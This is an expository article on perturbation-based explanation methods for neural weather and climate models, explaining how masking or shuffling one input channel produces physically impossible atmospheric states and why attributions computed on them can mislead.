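# Physically Impossible Inputs in Perturbation-Based Explanations of Weather Models

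## Channels, masks and attributions

Neural networks now turn stacks of gridded data into weather forecasts, rainfall maps and air-quality estimates, and the people who build or use these networks often want to know which data an output depended on. One way to find out is perturbation-based explanation, in which an analyst masks or alters part of the input, runs the network again, and treats the change in its output or skill as a measure of how much that part mattered. The resulting score is called an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the term only for dividing a prediction into one number per input feature, and distinguishes it from "explanation", which also covers rules, comparable past cases and "what if" scenarios.

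Physics ties weather variables together, so changing one and leaving the rest alone can create a state that never occurs in the atmosphere. The network's reaction to such a state may reveal little about how it treats real weather.

### The input as a stack of maps

A neural network receives a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so the input's shape is height × width × 3. A weather input has the same form but more grids, called channels. Its shape is height × width × C, where C is the number of channels. Each channel holds one physical variable at one vertical level and time, or one band of a satellite instrument.

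The rainfall model for China in *A Dual-TransUNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Source Precipitation Merging* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) takes 388,531 numbers as input for each day, in 11 channels on a grid of 143 latitudes by 247 longitudes. Six channels are existing estimates of the day's rainfall, mostly from satellites. Four come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physical model: surface pressure, air temperature and dew point at two metres, and moisture in the top seven centimetres of soil. The last is a probability of rain from an earlier network. Global forecasting models take in far more numbers because they need most variables at many heights.

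Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, point out that channels play different roles in photographs and geoscientific grids. The three channels of a photograph jointly encode the colour of each pixel, and people rarely want to know how important "green" was to recognising a dog. In a geoscientific grid, each channel is a separate quantity, such as elevation or northward wind, so it is natural to ask which variable mattered. Narayanan and Bergen also list strong correlation between features among the traits that distinguish geoscientific data from photographs. Most problems with channel attributions arise because the channels have separate meanings but vary together.

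### Replace, run again, compare

Perturbation-based methods replace part of the input, run the model again and record the difference. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that work this way and showed that three choices are enough to specify any of them: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results as a score or a selection of features. Most models require every input to be present, so an analyst cannot remove a channel by leaving it out and has to supply a replacement value, which much of the literature calls a baseline.

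As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's rain in one town from maps of humidity, temperature and surface pressure. With the real maps it forecasts 12 mm, and 10 mm then falls. An analyst replaces the humidity map with its long-term average, keeps the other two maps, and runs the network again. The forecast drops to 5 mm. The analyst then repeats the test for temperature and for pressure, replacing one map at a time.

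| Channel replaced | Forecast (mm) | Drop in forecast (mm) | Error (mm) | Rise in error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | 2 | – |
| Humidity | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Temperature | 11 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pressure | 9 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Humidity ranks first on both measures, but they disagree about pressure. Replacing pressure moved the forecast by 3 mm, but this happened to reduce the error, so its score by error is negative. Negative scores also occur in practice. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, removed channels one at a time from a network that estimates fine-particle pollution across Europe, and measured the rise in error over one test region. A coarse pollution forecast and maps of built-up land mattered most. A satellite measure of airborne particles and a population map scored slightly below zero, which they suggest may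 be due to noise, redundancy or a poor match with the local corrections the network has to make.

The table is a local explanation, meaning that it explains a single forecast. If the analyst repeats the error calculation for every day in a test set and averages the results, they get a global ranking of channels for the model as a whole. The two can differ a good deal. Pressure might matter most on the day a deep low passes through but matter little in the yearly average. A forecaster who wants to know why the model predicted a particular flash flood needs a local explanation, while someone deciding which data feed to keep paying for needs the global ranking.

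### Occlusion, permutation importance, LIME and SHAP

The calculation in the table uses occlusion, the simplest version of this approach, which replaces one part of the input at a time with a fixed value. The method became known through image recognition. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph while monitoring the classifier's output, to learn whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on the surroundings. In gridded data the fixed value is often zero, and its meaning depends on how the data were prepared. Ye and colleagues, for instance, subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so zero stands for average conditions.

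Permutation importance shuffles one feature between samples, instead of replacing it with a fixed value, and measures how much skill the model loses. The shuffled data contains only real maps, but in false pairings, such as Monday's humidity map with Thursday's pressure map. Because the method needs many samples and a skill score, it yields a global ranking of features. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, trace it to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, large collections of decision trees. They also describe how Molina and colleagues (2021) applied it to a network that classifies thunderstorms, shuffling each of 20 variables 500 times.

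LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many parts of the input at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain a single prediction of any classifier. It generates variants of the input with random parts switched off, runs the original model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. For photographs, the parts are patches of neighbouring pixels, and a patch that is switched off takes the average of the pixels around it. In the rain example, the parts could be the three channels, which allow only eight on-off combinations.

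SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide up a prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added to the input. To see it work, keep the real temperature map throughout the rain example and suppose that the forecast is 3 mm with humidity and pressure both replaced. Adding humidity first raises the forecast from 3 to 9 mm, a gain of 6. Adding it after pressure raises it from 5 to 12 mm, a gain of 7. Humidity's Shapley value is the average, 6.5 mm. The same sum for pressure gives 2 and 3, so 2.5 mm. Together they make 9 mm, exactly the distance from 3 to 12, whereas the occlusion scores of 7 and 3 add up to 10. In general, for a set F of n features and a forecast v(S) with only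 the features in S present, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of F that does not contain i.

Eleven channels have 2,048 subsets, so software normally estimates Shapley values from a sample of them or uses a shortcut. The definition of the Shapley value also leaves open how to calculate v(S), the value for a subset S of channels. The values that replace the absent channels can take the remaining channels into account or ignore them, and the two methods give different results when channels are correlated.

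These methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions about absence and comparison, and that a heatmap published without those assumptions is incomplete.

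### Masking a place and masking a variable

Masking can mean blanking out a patch of the map in every channel or blanking out one channel over the whole map. A patch mask measures where the useful information lies. For example, *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) divides a velocity field into four equal zones, sets one zone at a time to zero, and records the rise in squared error. A channel mask measures which variable carries the information. *LiteInception* (2026), on fault diagnosis in light aircraft, applies both kinds to sensor records, where time takes the place of the map. It hides a short stretch of the flight with a sliding window and, in a separate test, sets the whole record of one sensor to zero.

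Masking a patch and masking a channel damage the input in different ways. Outside a masked patch, all the variables at a grid point still come from the same moment of the same weather, so the unrealistic parts of the input are the patch and its edge. Masking a channel creates no edge, but every grid point then combines a substitute value with genuine ones.

Some methods mix the two. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) apply RISE to Aurora, a global weather model from Microsoft. RISE draws many random masks and estimates how the output varies with each grid cell's visibility. Their version perturbs one variable at a time, replacing it with a smoothed copy at every pressure level wherever the mask hides the map. It leaves unchanged all other variables and the perturbed variable at the earlier of the model's two input times. A single run can therefore combine a smoothed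 temperature column with the original humidity at the same location and the original temperature from a few hours earlier.

### Why forecasters use these methods

Occlusion, permutation importance and LIME are attractive mainly because they need no access to a model's internals. Anyone who can submit an input and read the output can run them on a neural network, a random forest or a model whose owner keeps the code private. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, give this as the usual reason for choosing perturbation over methods that trace a prediction backward through the layers. In the report, which was written for a European Union programme and is hosted by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), they also suggest that importance scores could help show how much a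 source of observations reduces forecast error, and so inform funding decisions. They warn against basing those decisions on the scores alone.

Space-weather forecasters, who predict solar eruptions and their effects near Earth, have similar needs. Mervyn, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SWXAI*, present a software library that provides occlusion, LIME and SHAP through one interface. One of its examples is a solar-flare classifier whose input is measurements of the Sun's magnetic field at 60 time steps, 12 minutes apart. For each measured quantity, occlusion produces a curve that shows how far the predicted flare probability shifts when that quantity is hidden at a given time. The classifier is an interval-based model outside the usual deep-learning software, so a method that needs only inputs and outputs is convenient.

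SHAP is a partial exception, because the name covers several ways of estimating the same quantity. Ye and colleagues used a variant that requires access to the internals of their rainfall network, because it passes multipliers back through the layers. Surface pressure received 10.96% of the total contribution, the highest share among the four meteorological variables, and soil moisture received 0.22%. They link pressure's high share to air converging and rising where pressure is low, and soil moisture's low share to rain wetting the soil far more than wet soil causes rain. Both explanations are plausible, but the percentages describe only the network and the chosen comparison data. The method could also produce a ranking that agrees with textbook meteorology regardless of what the network had learned.

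Explaining a model without using its internals also takes many runs. Koprolin and colleagues compared RISE maps from two independent draws of random masks and found an average correlation of about 0.06 with 32 masks, the smallest number they used, and 0.68 with 1,024. They did not apply RISE to multi-step forecasts because of the computing time.

### Faithful to what?

Ribeiro and colleagues set out to make explanations "interpretable and faithful". Faithfulness is how far an attribution reflects what the model does, and it must be specified for a particular set of inputs. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs for the altered variants, so a good fit establishes faithfulness on those variants. Whether it extends to the inputs the model receives in use depends on how closely the variants resemble them.

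The 7 mm attributed to humidity in the rain example is faithful in one sense, because the network does forecast 5 mm when given an average humidity map and that day's temperature and pressure. The figure also describes how the network handles weather if days like that occur. Otherwise, the altered input is off-distribution, meaning that the training data contain nothing of its kind, and no observation ever corrected the network's forecasts for such inputs. Other authors call these inputs "out-of-distribution" or "off-manifold". Physically impossible inputs are a stricter category because they also break a physical law or an exact relation between channels. An average humidity map combined with a deep low may be rare but still possible.

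Mahendran and colleagues list this problem among the limits of explainability for large forecasting models such as ECMWF's AIFS and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. They write that many methods assume features are independent and so, on strongly correlated weather data, give weight to combinations that are very unlikely or even physically impossible.

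## How changing one channel produces an impossible atmosphere

The independence assumption enters when the analyst chooses a replacement value. Suppose an archive holds a humidity map and a pressure map for each day. Both maps for a given day come from the same atmosphere, so the archive is a sample from their joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of humidity and pressure occurs. Permutation importance breaks up these pairs by shuffling, so any humidity map can accompany any pressure map. The shuffled archive is therefore a sample from the product of their two separate distributions.

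Write xⱼ for the channel under test and x₋ⱼ for the channels that the analyst keeps. Real weather follows

p(xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) × p(x₋ⱼ),

while the shuffled data follow p(xⱼ) × p(x₋ⱼ). The conditional distribution p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) contains only values that occur together with the kept channels. The marginal distribution p(xⱼ) contains every value the channel takes at any time. Marginal replacement draws the new value from p(xⱼ), and conditional replacement draws it from p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ). The two coincide only if the channel is independent of the rest. A fixed value, such as zero or the long-term average, ignores the kept channels just as a marginal draw does.

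Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that shuffling data about people can produce retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records gender tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Such errors are harder to spot in weather data, because each map in a false pairing still looks realistic on its own.

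Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) warn in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* that a replacement value from another real sample can still form an unrealistic combination with the other features. SHAP in its usual form can have the same problem because it takes its replacement values from other samples. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes this replacement as splicing data points together, which is justified only if all the features are independent.

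### Two channels with a correlation of 0.95

Setting one channel to an ordinary value can move an input far from real data. For example, two channels at one grid point could be the temperatures at neighbouring pressure levels, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both are Gaussian and their correlation is 0.95, the real pairs form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal of a scatter plot.

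The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of such a cloud, taking into account how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. For two rescaled channels with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

and the share of real pairs that lie further out is exp(−d²/2).

| Pair (x₁, x₂) | d² | Share of real pairs further out |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.1 | 13% |
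| (1, 0) | 10.3 | 0.6% |
| (4, 4) | 16.4 | 1 in 3,700 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 19.6 | 1 in 18,000 |
| (2, 0) | 41.0 | 1 in 800 million |

The pair (2, 2) represents a warm day at both levels, and about one real day in eight is more unusual. Replacing the second channel with its mean gives (2, 0). Zero is the second channel's most common value, but the pair is close to a one-in-a-billion event. When the first channel is 2, the second has a conditional mean of 1.9 and a conditional standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, so zero is about six standard deviations below that mean. Real weather is not exactly Gaussian, so the one-in-a-billion figure should not be taken literally, but six standard deviations is extreme under most assumptions.

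When the second channel is set to its mean, d² is x₁² / 0.0975, which grows with the square of the first channel's departure from average. Replacing a channel with its mean on an unremarkable day therefore changes little and leaves a plausible input. The least plausible inputs come from days of extreme heat or deep storms, which are usually the days people want explained.

Looking at one channel at a time can also mislead. The pair (0.7, −0.7) is rarer than (4, 4), even though its channels are each less than one standard deviation from average and those in (4, 4) are each four standard deviations away, enough to stand out as records.

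Shuffling creates unrealistic pairs throughout the dataset. For real pairs, d² averages 2. For shuffled pairs it averages 2 / (1 − ρ²), or about 20.5, and roughly 41% of them fall outside the contour that encloses 99.9% of the real ones. Hooker and Mentch plotted a similar case with a correlation of 0.9. Their real points cluster along the diagonal of a square, while the points that permutation importance uses fill the square. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same pattern with a correlation of 0.95.

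### Temperature and dew point

A correlation describes what usually happens, but physical limits also constrain some channels. The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool before its water vapour starts to condense. It cannot rise much above the air temperature, because the excess vapour would already have condensed. The rainfall network for China discussed earlier takes both quantities as channels, so an occlusion test would change one and leave the other unchanged.

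Suppose the air temperature in a grid cell is 12 °C and the dew point is 8 °C. Relative humidity is the actual vapour pressure divided by the greatest vapour pressure that the air can hold at its temperature. The Magnus formula, in the version in NPL's *Units for saturation and condensation*, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, gives that maximum in pascals for a temperature t in °C:

e(t) = 611.2 × exp[17.62t / (243.12 + t)].

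The actual vapour pressure is e(8), or 1,071 Pa, and the maximum at 12 °C is 1,400 Pa, so the relative humidity is 77%. If the analyst changes the temperature to 2 °C and keeps the dew point, the maximum falls to 706 Pa and the relative humidity rises to 152%. In real air near the ground, the surplus vapour would have condensed into fog or dew long before the humidity got that high.

The temperature of 36 °F and the dew point of 46 °F are each unremarkable on their own. MADIS, a US government system that collects and checks weather observations, accepts air temperatures from −60 to 130 °F and dew points from −90 to 90 °F. But the pair fails a separate check. According to MADIS's *Meteorological Surface Quality Control Checks*, the system flags both observations if the dew point exceeds the temperature at the same station.

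If the replacement temperature is 20 °C instead of 2 °C, the relative humidity drops to 46%, which is dry but possible. A shuffled temperature map therefore breaks the limit only in cells where the new temperature is below the kept dew point. If the network takes relative humidity instead of dew point, changing 12 °C to 2 °C leaves the humidity at 77% and breaks no limit. But 77% at 2 °C means only about half as much water vapour as at 12 °C, so the test has changed the moisture as well as the temperature.

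### Heights and temperatures

Weather models usually describe the upper air on surfaces of equal pressure. They store the height at which the pressure has fallen to a given value, such as 500 hPa, which is about half the pressure at sea level. They often store this height as geopotential, which is roughly height multiplied by gravity. The vertical distance between two pressure surfaces is the thickness of the layer between them. Warm air expands, so a warm layer is thicker than a cold one.

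The hypsometric equation puts this into numbers:

h = (R T̄ᵥ / g) × ln(p₁ / p₂).

Here h is the thickness of the layer between pressures p₁ and p₂, R is the gas constant for dry air, g is gravity, and T̄ᵥ is the layer's mean virtual temperature (temperature with a small correction for moisture). The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Hypsometric equation* derives the equation from the ideal gas law and hydrostatic balance, the balance between gravity and the upward push of pressure. Each kelvin of warming thickens the layer between 1000 and 500 hPa by about 20 m. In a worked example from the University of Washington, this layer is 5,481 m thick over Oakland, where it averages 270 K, and 5,278 m thick over Seattle, where it averages 260 K.

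Suppose an analyst replaces the 500 hPa height map, and the new value at some grid point is 200 m higher than the old one. If the 1000 hPa height is unchanged, the layer between the two levels must be about 10 K warmer. But the analyst has not changed the temperature channels, which still describe the colder layer, so the input implies two incompatible temperatures for the same air.

Most models store several levels in between, which makes the mismatch larger. *The Operational Complex Quality Control of Radiosonde Heights and Temperatures* (Collins, 2001) gives coefficients equivalent to 9.8 m per kelvin for the layer from 700 to 500 hPa and 6.5 m per kelvin for the layer from 500 to 400 hPa. If only the 500 hPa height rises by 200 m, the layer below it must be about 20 K warmer than its temperature channels indicate, and the layer above it about 31 K colder. Forecasting centres accept only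 far smaller mismatches. The limits in MADIS's *Radiosonde Quality Control Checks* are 25 m for the lower layer and 20 m for the upper one. A scheme from COSMO, a European group of weather services, allows a mean temperature error of about 3.5 K in layers about 200 hPa deep.

These checks exist because the heights and temperatures in weather balloon reports are redundant. As Collins explains, the balloon measures temperature and humidity at each pressure, the station calculates the heights from them with the hypsometric equation, and the report includes both. If a digit changes in transmission, the heights and temperatures no longer agree, so the forecasting centre can detect the error and usually correct it. Masking one height channel creates the same kind of mismatch, but at every grid point.

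In most AI weather models, no rule ties these channels together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, note that such models predict geopotential, temperature and humidity as separate channels. To measure the mismatch in a global state, they calculate each layer's thickness twice, once from geopotential and once from temperature and humidity, and take the root mean square of the difference over all grid points and layers. In daily ERA5 states from 2000 to 2015, this figure ranges from 83.2 to 144.7 m² s⁻². It is not zero, partly because averaging the temperatures at the top and bottom of a layer only approximates the layer's mean. On their 13 pressure levels, adding 200 m to the 500 hPa height everywhere would change the thickness of two of the twelve layers by about 1,960 m² s⁻² each and raise the root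 mean square to around 800 m² s⁻², more than five times the highest ERA5 value.

The same conflict arises when the analyst changes temperature and keeps the heights. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a framework for testing the physical consistency of AI forecasts, gives the example of a model that predicts a spike in temperature without a proportional increase in the distance between pressure levels. Smoothing Aurora's temperature maps, as described earlier, is a milder change of the same kind.

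Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) deliberately made such a substitution in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They tested whether correct temperatures would pull a model's other variables towards the truth, as they do in physics-based forecasting. They let four AI models run freely for 30 days, by which time the forecasts had drifted away from the real weather. They then replaced the temperature channels every six hours with values from ERA5 or a similar reanalysis and left the other variables as predicted. Each inserted temperature was realistic for its date, but at first the winds and heights came from a different weather situation. Three of the models take two successive states as input, so the first insertion also put a corrected temperature map right after an uncorrected one. GraphCast became unstable when they replaced temperatures at all 37 of its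 levels, and the final experiments left out the top 11.

### Wind and pressure

Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows roughly along the contours of a height map instead of straight from high to low. The force from the pressure difference and the deflecting effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, a state known as geostrophic balance. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the balanced wind as

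v = (1/f) k̂ × ∇Φ, with f = 2Ω sin φ,

where Φ is geopotential, k̂ points upward, Ω is the Earth's rotation rate and φ is latitude. At 45° latitude, a 500 hPa surface that drops by 200 m over 1,000 km goes with a wind of about 19 m/s.

If an analyst replaces the height map with a constant, the slope disappears and the balanced wind is zero, but the wind channels still hold 19 m/s. If the analyst uses another day's map instead, the unchanged winds may circle a low that the new map doesn't contain.

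Where temperature varies horizontally, the wind must change with height, a relation called thermal wind balance. At 45°, a temperature drop of 10 K per 1,000 km towards the pole adds about 15 m/s of westerly wind between 850 and 500 hPa. An analyst who replaces the temperature maps with a single average value removes the temperature difference but leaves the wind's change with height.

An input can satisfy one of these relations and violate another. Adding 200 m to the 500 hPa height everywhere leaves every slope on the map unchanged, so the winds at that level stay in balance. But the layers above and below now have impossible thicknesses, which an analyst who checked only the wind would miss.

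Geostrophic balance is also much looser than the link between height and temperature. The formula fails at the equator, where f is zero, and it holds well only for weather systems hundreds of kilometres across or more. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) finds that GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather are about as balanced as the ERA5 reanalysis once ERA5 is smoothed to the detail each model can resolve. Some imbalance is therefore normal, and it suggests an unphysical input only when it is much larger than in real data at the same scale and latitude.

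### Channels computed from other channels

The tightest constraints are arithmetic, because some channels are calculated from others. FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog in Texas, takes as inputs the air temperature, the sea-surface temperature and the difference between them. If the air is at 18 °C and the sea at 22 °C, the difference channel holds −4. Replacing the air temperature with 24 °C makes the true difference +2, but the difference channel still holds −4. According to that channel the air is colder than the water, but according to the two temperature channels it is warmer, which is the usual setting for sea fog. Krell and colleagues report that the network also receives the dew point minus the sea temperature, as well as both relative humidity and the gap between temperature and dew point.

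An equation of this kind holds exactly, apart from rounding, so even a small change to one of its channels breaks it. The problem also occurs outside meteorology. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), on telescopes that record flashes of light from gamma rays, discusses a density feature that analysts calculate from the brightness, width and length of each flash. Shuffling any one of these four features alone produces combinations that never appear in nature.

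The problem also affects calendar inputs, which are easy to overlook. GraphCast receives the time of year as a sine and a cosine, whose squares always add up to 1. Setting the sine to zero on a day when the cosine is 0.5 makes the sum 0.25, which matches no date.

No exact equation links satellite bands, but neighbouring bands often record nearly the same thing. For example, two infrared bands in which the atmosphere is fairly transparent both show the top of a thick storm cloud as very cold. If an analyst replaces one band with its clear-sky average, the input shows a storm in one band and warm ground at the same spot in the other. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) describes a similar case for models that infer the composition of an atmosphere from its infrared spectrum. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres can arise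 only if the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide. The values at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres would then be high as well, so raising the 4.3-micrometre value alone yields a spectrum that no atmosphere would produce.

### Random noise on a regional forecast

Methods other than masking can also produce such inputs. In *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network trained on regional data from Météo-France, the French weather service. Their poster for the May 2026 European Geosciences Union meeting lists 21 input channels. Five hold temperature, humidity, precipitation and two wind components at the surface. The other 16 hold temperature, geopotential and the two wind components at each of four pressure levels. The team asked how the east-west wind component affected the network's rainfall forecast.

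Essafouri and colleagues judged SHAP and other perturbation methods too slow for such a large grid, so they used gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes. One of their methods, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input, calculates the gradient, repeats this 50 times and averages the results. It therefore evaluates the network on altered weather, even though it masks nothing. The researchers list as a limitation that adding random noise to an atmosphere in equilibrium creates "physically impossible states", for example by violating conservation of mass.

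Mass conservation requires that when air flows apart horizontally, other air rises or sinks to replace it. The grid cells in this dataset are 2.5 km wide. If noise makes the wind leaving one side of a cell 1 m/s faster than the wind entering the opposite side, the extra outflow would remove a cell's volume of air in about 40 minutes. Independent noise creates such outflows and inflows in neighbouring cells across the map, with no weather system to account for them. The poster does not measure how badly the noisy states violate mass conservation, and the 21 channels do not include the vertical wind needed to test it. The link between geopotential and temperature at the four upper levels would be easier to check. The team proposes to replace the noise with physically admissible perturbations in future work.

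### Impossible, unseen or merely rare

A dew point 6 °C above the air temperature breaks a physical limit, and a difference channel that does not match its parts breaks an identity, so both are physically impossible in the strict sense. The hydrostatic balance is only approximate, so the analyst first has to know how closely real data follow it. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Hydrostatic equation* gives the error as less than 0.01% for motions on the scale of a cyclone, but notes that vertical accelerations in extreme thunderstorms and mountain waves can reach 1% of gravity or more. Even an acceleration of 1% of gravity throughout the layer from 1000 to 500 hPa would change its thickness by only about 55 m. A mismatch of 200 m would require nearly 4%, so a storm is not a plausible explanation.

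The amount of imbalance to expect also depends on the source of the data. The physical model behind ERA5 enforces hydrostatic balance, but *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) uses forecasts from MEPS, a regional system that does not. The study therefore compares the AI model's departures from balance with those in MEPS rather than with zero. An analyst who tests masked inputs to a regional model needs a similar reference.

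Other inputs break no physical law but have no counterpart in the training data. For example, shuffling can pair a January temperature map with the sunshine of a July day. That pairing violates no equation at a single moment, but the seasons do not produce it. Some unseen inputs, such as a heat wave hotter than any in the archive, will eventually occur. A forecaster has good reason to ask how the model would respond to the heat wave and little reason to ask about the mismatched seasons, although both are off-distribution.

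Real extremes can also look suspicious to a statistical filter. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses hydrostatic balance to check whether altered forecasts of Hurricane Ida remain physical, but warns that the balance may not hold near a real hurricane. Similarly, Collins says that quality control should keep a correct observation however far it departs from the forecast, and should reject or correct a wrong one even if the departure is small.

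The Mahalanobis distance alone cannot make these distinctions. It gives a high score both to a real storm with an unusual structure and to a spliced input that breaks a physical law. The standard formula also fails if one channel is an exact function of others, as the air–sea difference is, because it then divides by a spread of zero. A workable screen needs explicit tests for the limits, identities and balances that apply to the channels, plus a statistical measure for combinations that pass those tests but resemble nothing in the data.

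## Why the model's answer to an impossible input misleads

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on the training samples are close to the correct ones. A combination of channel values that never occurs adds nothing to the training error, so training never corrects the network's output for it. The network still produces a number for such an input, and that number depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training settings.

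*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) traces this to the training objective, which measures error only on data like the training data. Natural data fill a small part of the space of possible inputs, so many models can fit this data equally well but disagree on other inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents such disagreements in computer vision, medical imaging, genomics and other fields, where models with equally strong test results in the training domain could behave very differently in deployment. Masking a channel can reveal the same differences.

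### Four models that agree on all real data

Suppose two channels, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every real sample, and the correct output is their shared value. All four models below are then perfect on real data; for example, each outputs 2 at the sample (2, 2).

| Model | Output at (2, 0) | Change when x₂ is set to 0 | Change when x₁ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| x₂ | 0 | −2 | 0 |
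| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 22 | +20 | −22 |

Each score in the table correctly describes a model's formula. The first model scores 0 because its formula ignores x₂, but this does not show that x₂ is uninformative, since x₂ alone would be enough for a perfect forecast. The second model's score of −2 shows that its output depends entirely on x₂, but not that the task requires x₂. The third model's score of −1 reflects an even split between the channels, which is one of infinitely many splits with the same accuracy.

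The score of +20 shows that the fourth model reacts strongly to a difference between the channels. That difference is zero on every real sample, so the reaction never affects a real forecast. The reaction's size and sign come from the factor 10, which no data constrain. A factor of −10 would fit the data just as well and give a score of −20. The score would matter if the feed for x₂ failed and the software filled the gap with zeros, because the model would then receive (2, 0) as an input.

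Using Shapley values does not remove the problem. With zero as the replacement value for both channels, the Shapley values for the four models are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (22, −20). Each pair adds up to 2, as the method requires, so checking the total would not reveal the problem with the last pair.

### What decides between them

When a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on two inputs that are always equal, its final weights depend on their random starting values. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input, so both weights change by the same amount at every step and the gap between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.5) ends at (0.9, 0.1), while one that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) ends at (0.1, 0.9). Both models are perfect on real data, but setting x₂ to 0 at (2, 2) changes the first model's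 output by 0.2 and the second's by 1.8. A penalty on large weights, which many training procedures include, would pull both models towards an even split, and the score would then reflect the penalty.

Real channels are rarely identical, and the small differences between them constrain the model a little. But the more closely two channels agree, the less the data determine how the model responds when they differ. If two channels each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)). Suppose an extra term k(x₁ − x₂) goes unnoticed as long as it adds a typical error of no more than 0.1. With a correlation of 0.95, k can be as large as 0.32, and changing x₂ from 2 to 0 while x₁ stays at 2 shifts the output by up to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.9999, k can reach 7, and the same change can shift the output by 14.

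When the inputs satisfy an exact identity, k has no limit. For example, the fog network described earlier receives the air temperature, the sea temperature and their difference. It could include any multiple of (air − sea − difference) without changing any forecast from real data, because that expression is always zero for real data.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows how someone could exploit this freedom on purpose. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The new term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights on income and tax are now 400.1 and −1000, and an explanation based on those weights makes gender look negligible.

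The same example shows that even small perturbations can mislead. Anders and colleagues studied gradients and related methods, which measure the model's response at the real input. The gradient of the fourth model at (2, 2) is (11, −10), so the effect of even a tiny change to one channel alone depends on the arbitrary factor. Ordinary training does not favor a factor of 1000, but it does not rule out smaller ones.

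### Lost information and a strange input

The change measured after masking combines the loss of the channel's information with the strangeness of the new input. If r is the replacement value for channel j, then

f(r, x₋ⱼ) − f(x) = [E f(Xⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − f(x)] + [f(r, x₋ⱼ) − E f(Xⱼ, x₋ⱼ)],

where E averages over the values of channel j that occur together with the kept channels. The first bracket is the change from losing whatever the kept channels cannot supply. The second is the change from using r instead of values that fit the kept channels. In the four-model example, the only value of x₂ that occurs with x₁ = 2 is 2, so the first bracket is zero for every model. The scores of −2, −1 and +20 come entirely from the second bracket. An occlusion test gives only the sum.

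Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to a common version of this argument, that nobody can tell whether lost information or unfamiliar data caused a drop in performance. They reply that, for a single trained model, the output clearly changed because the analyst replaced some features. Asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model. The split above avoids this objection because both brackets use the same trained model.

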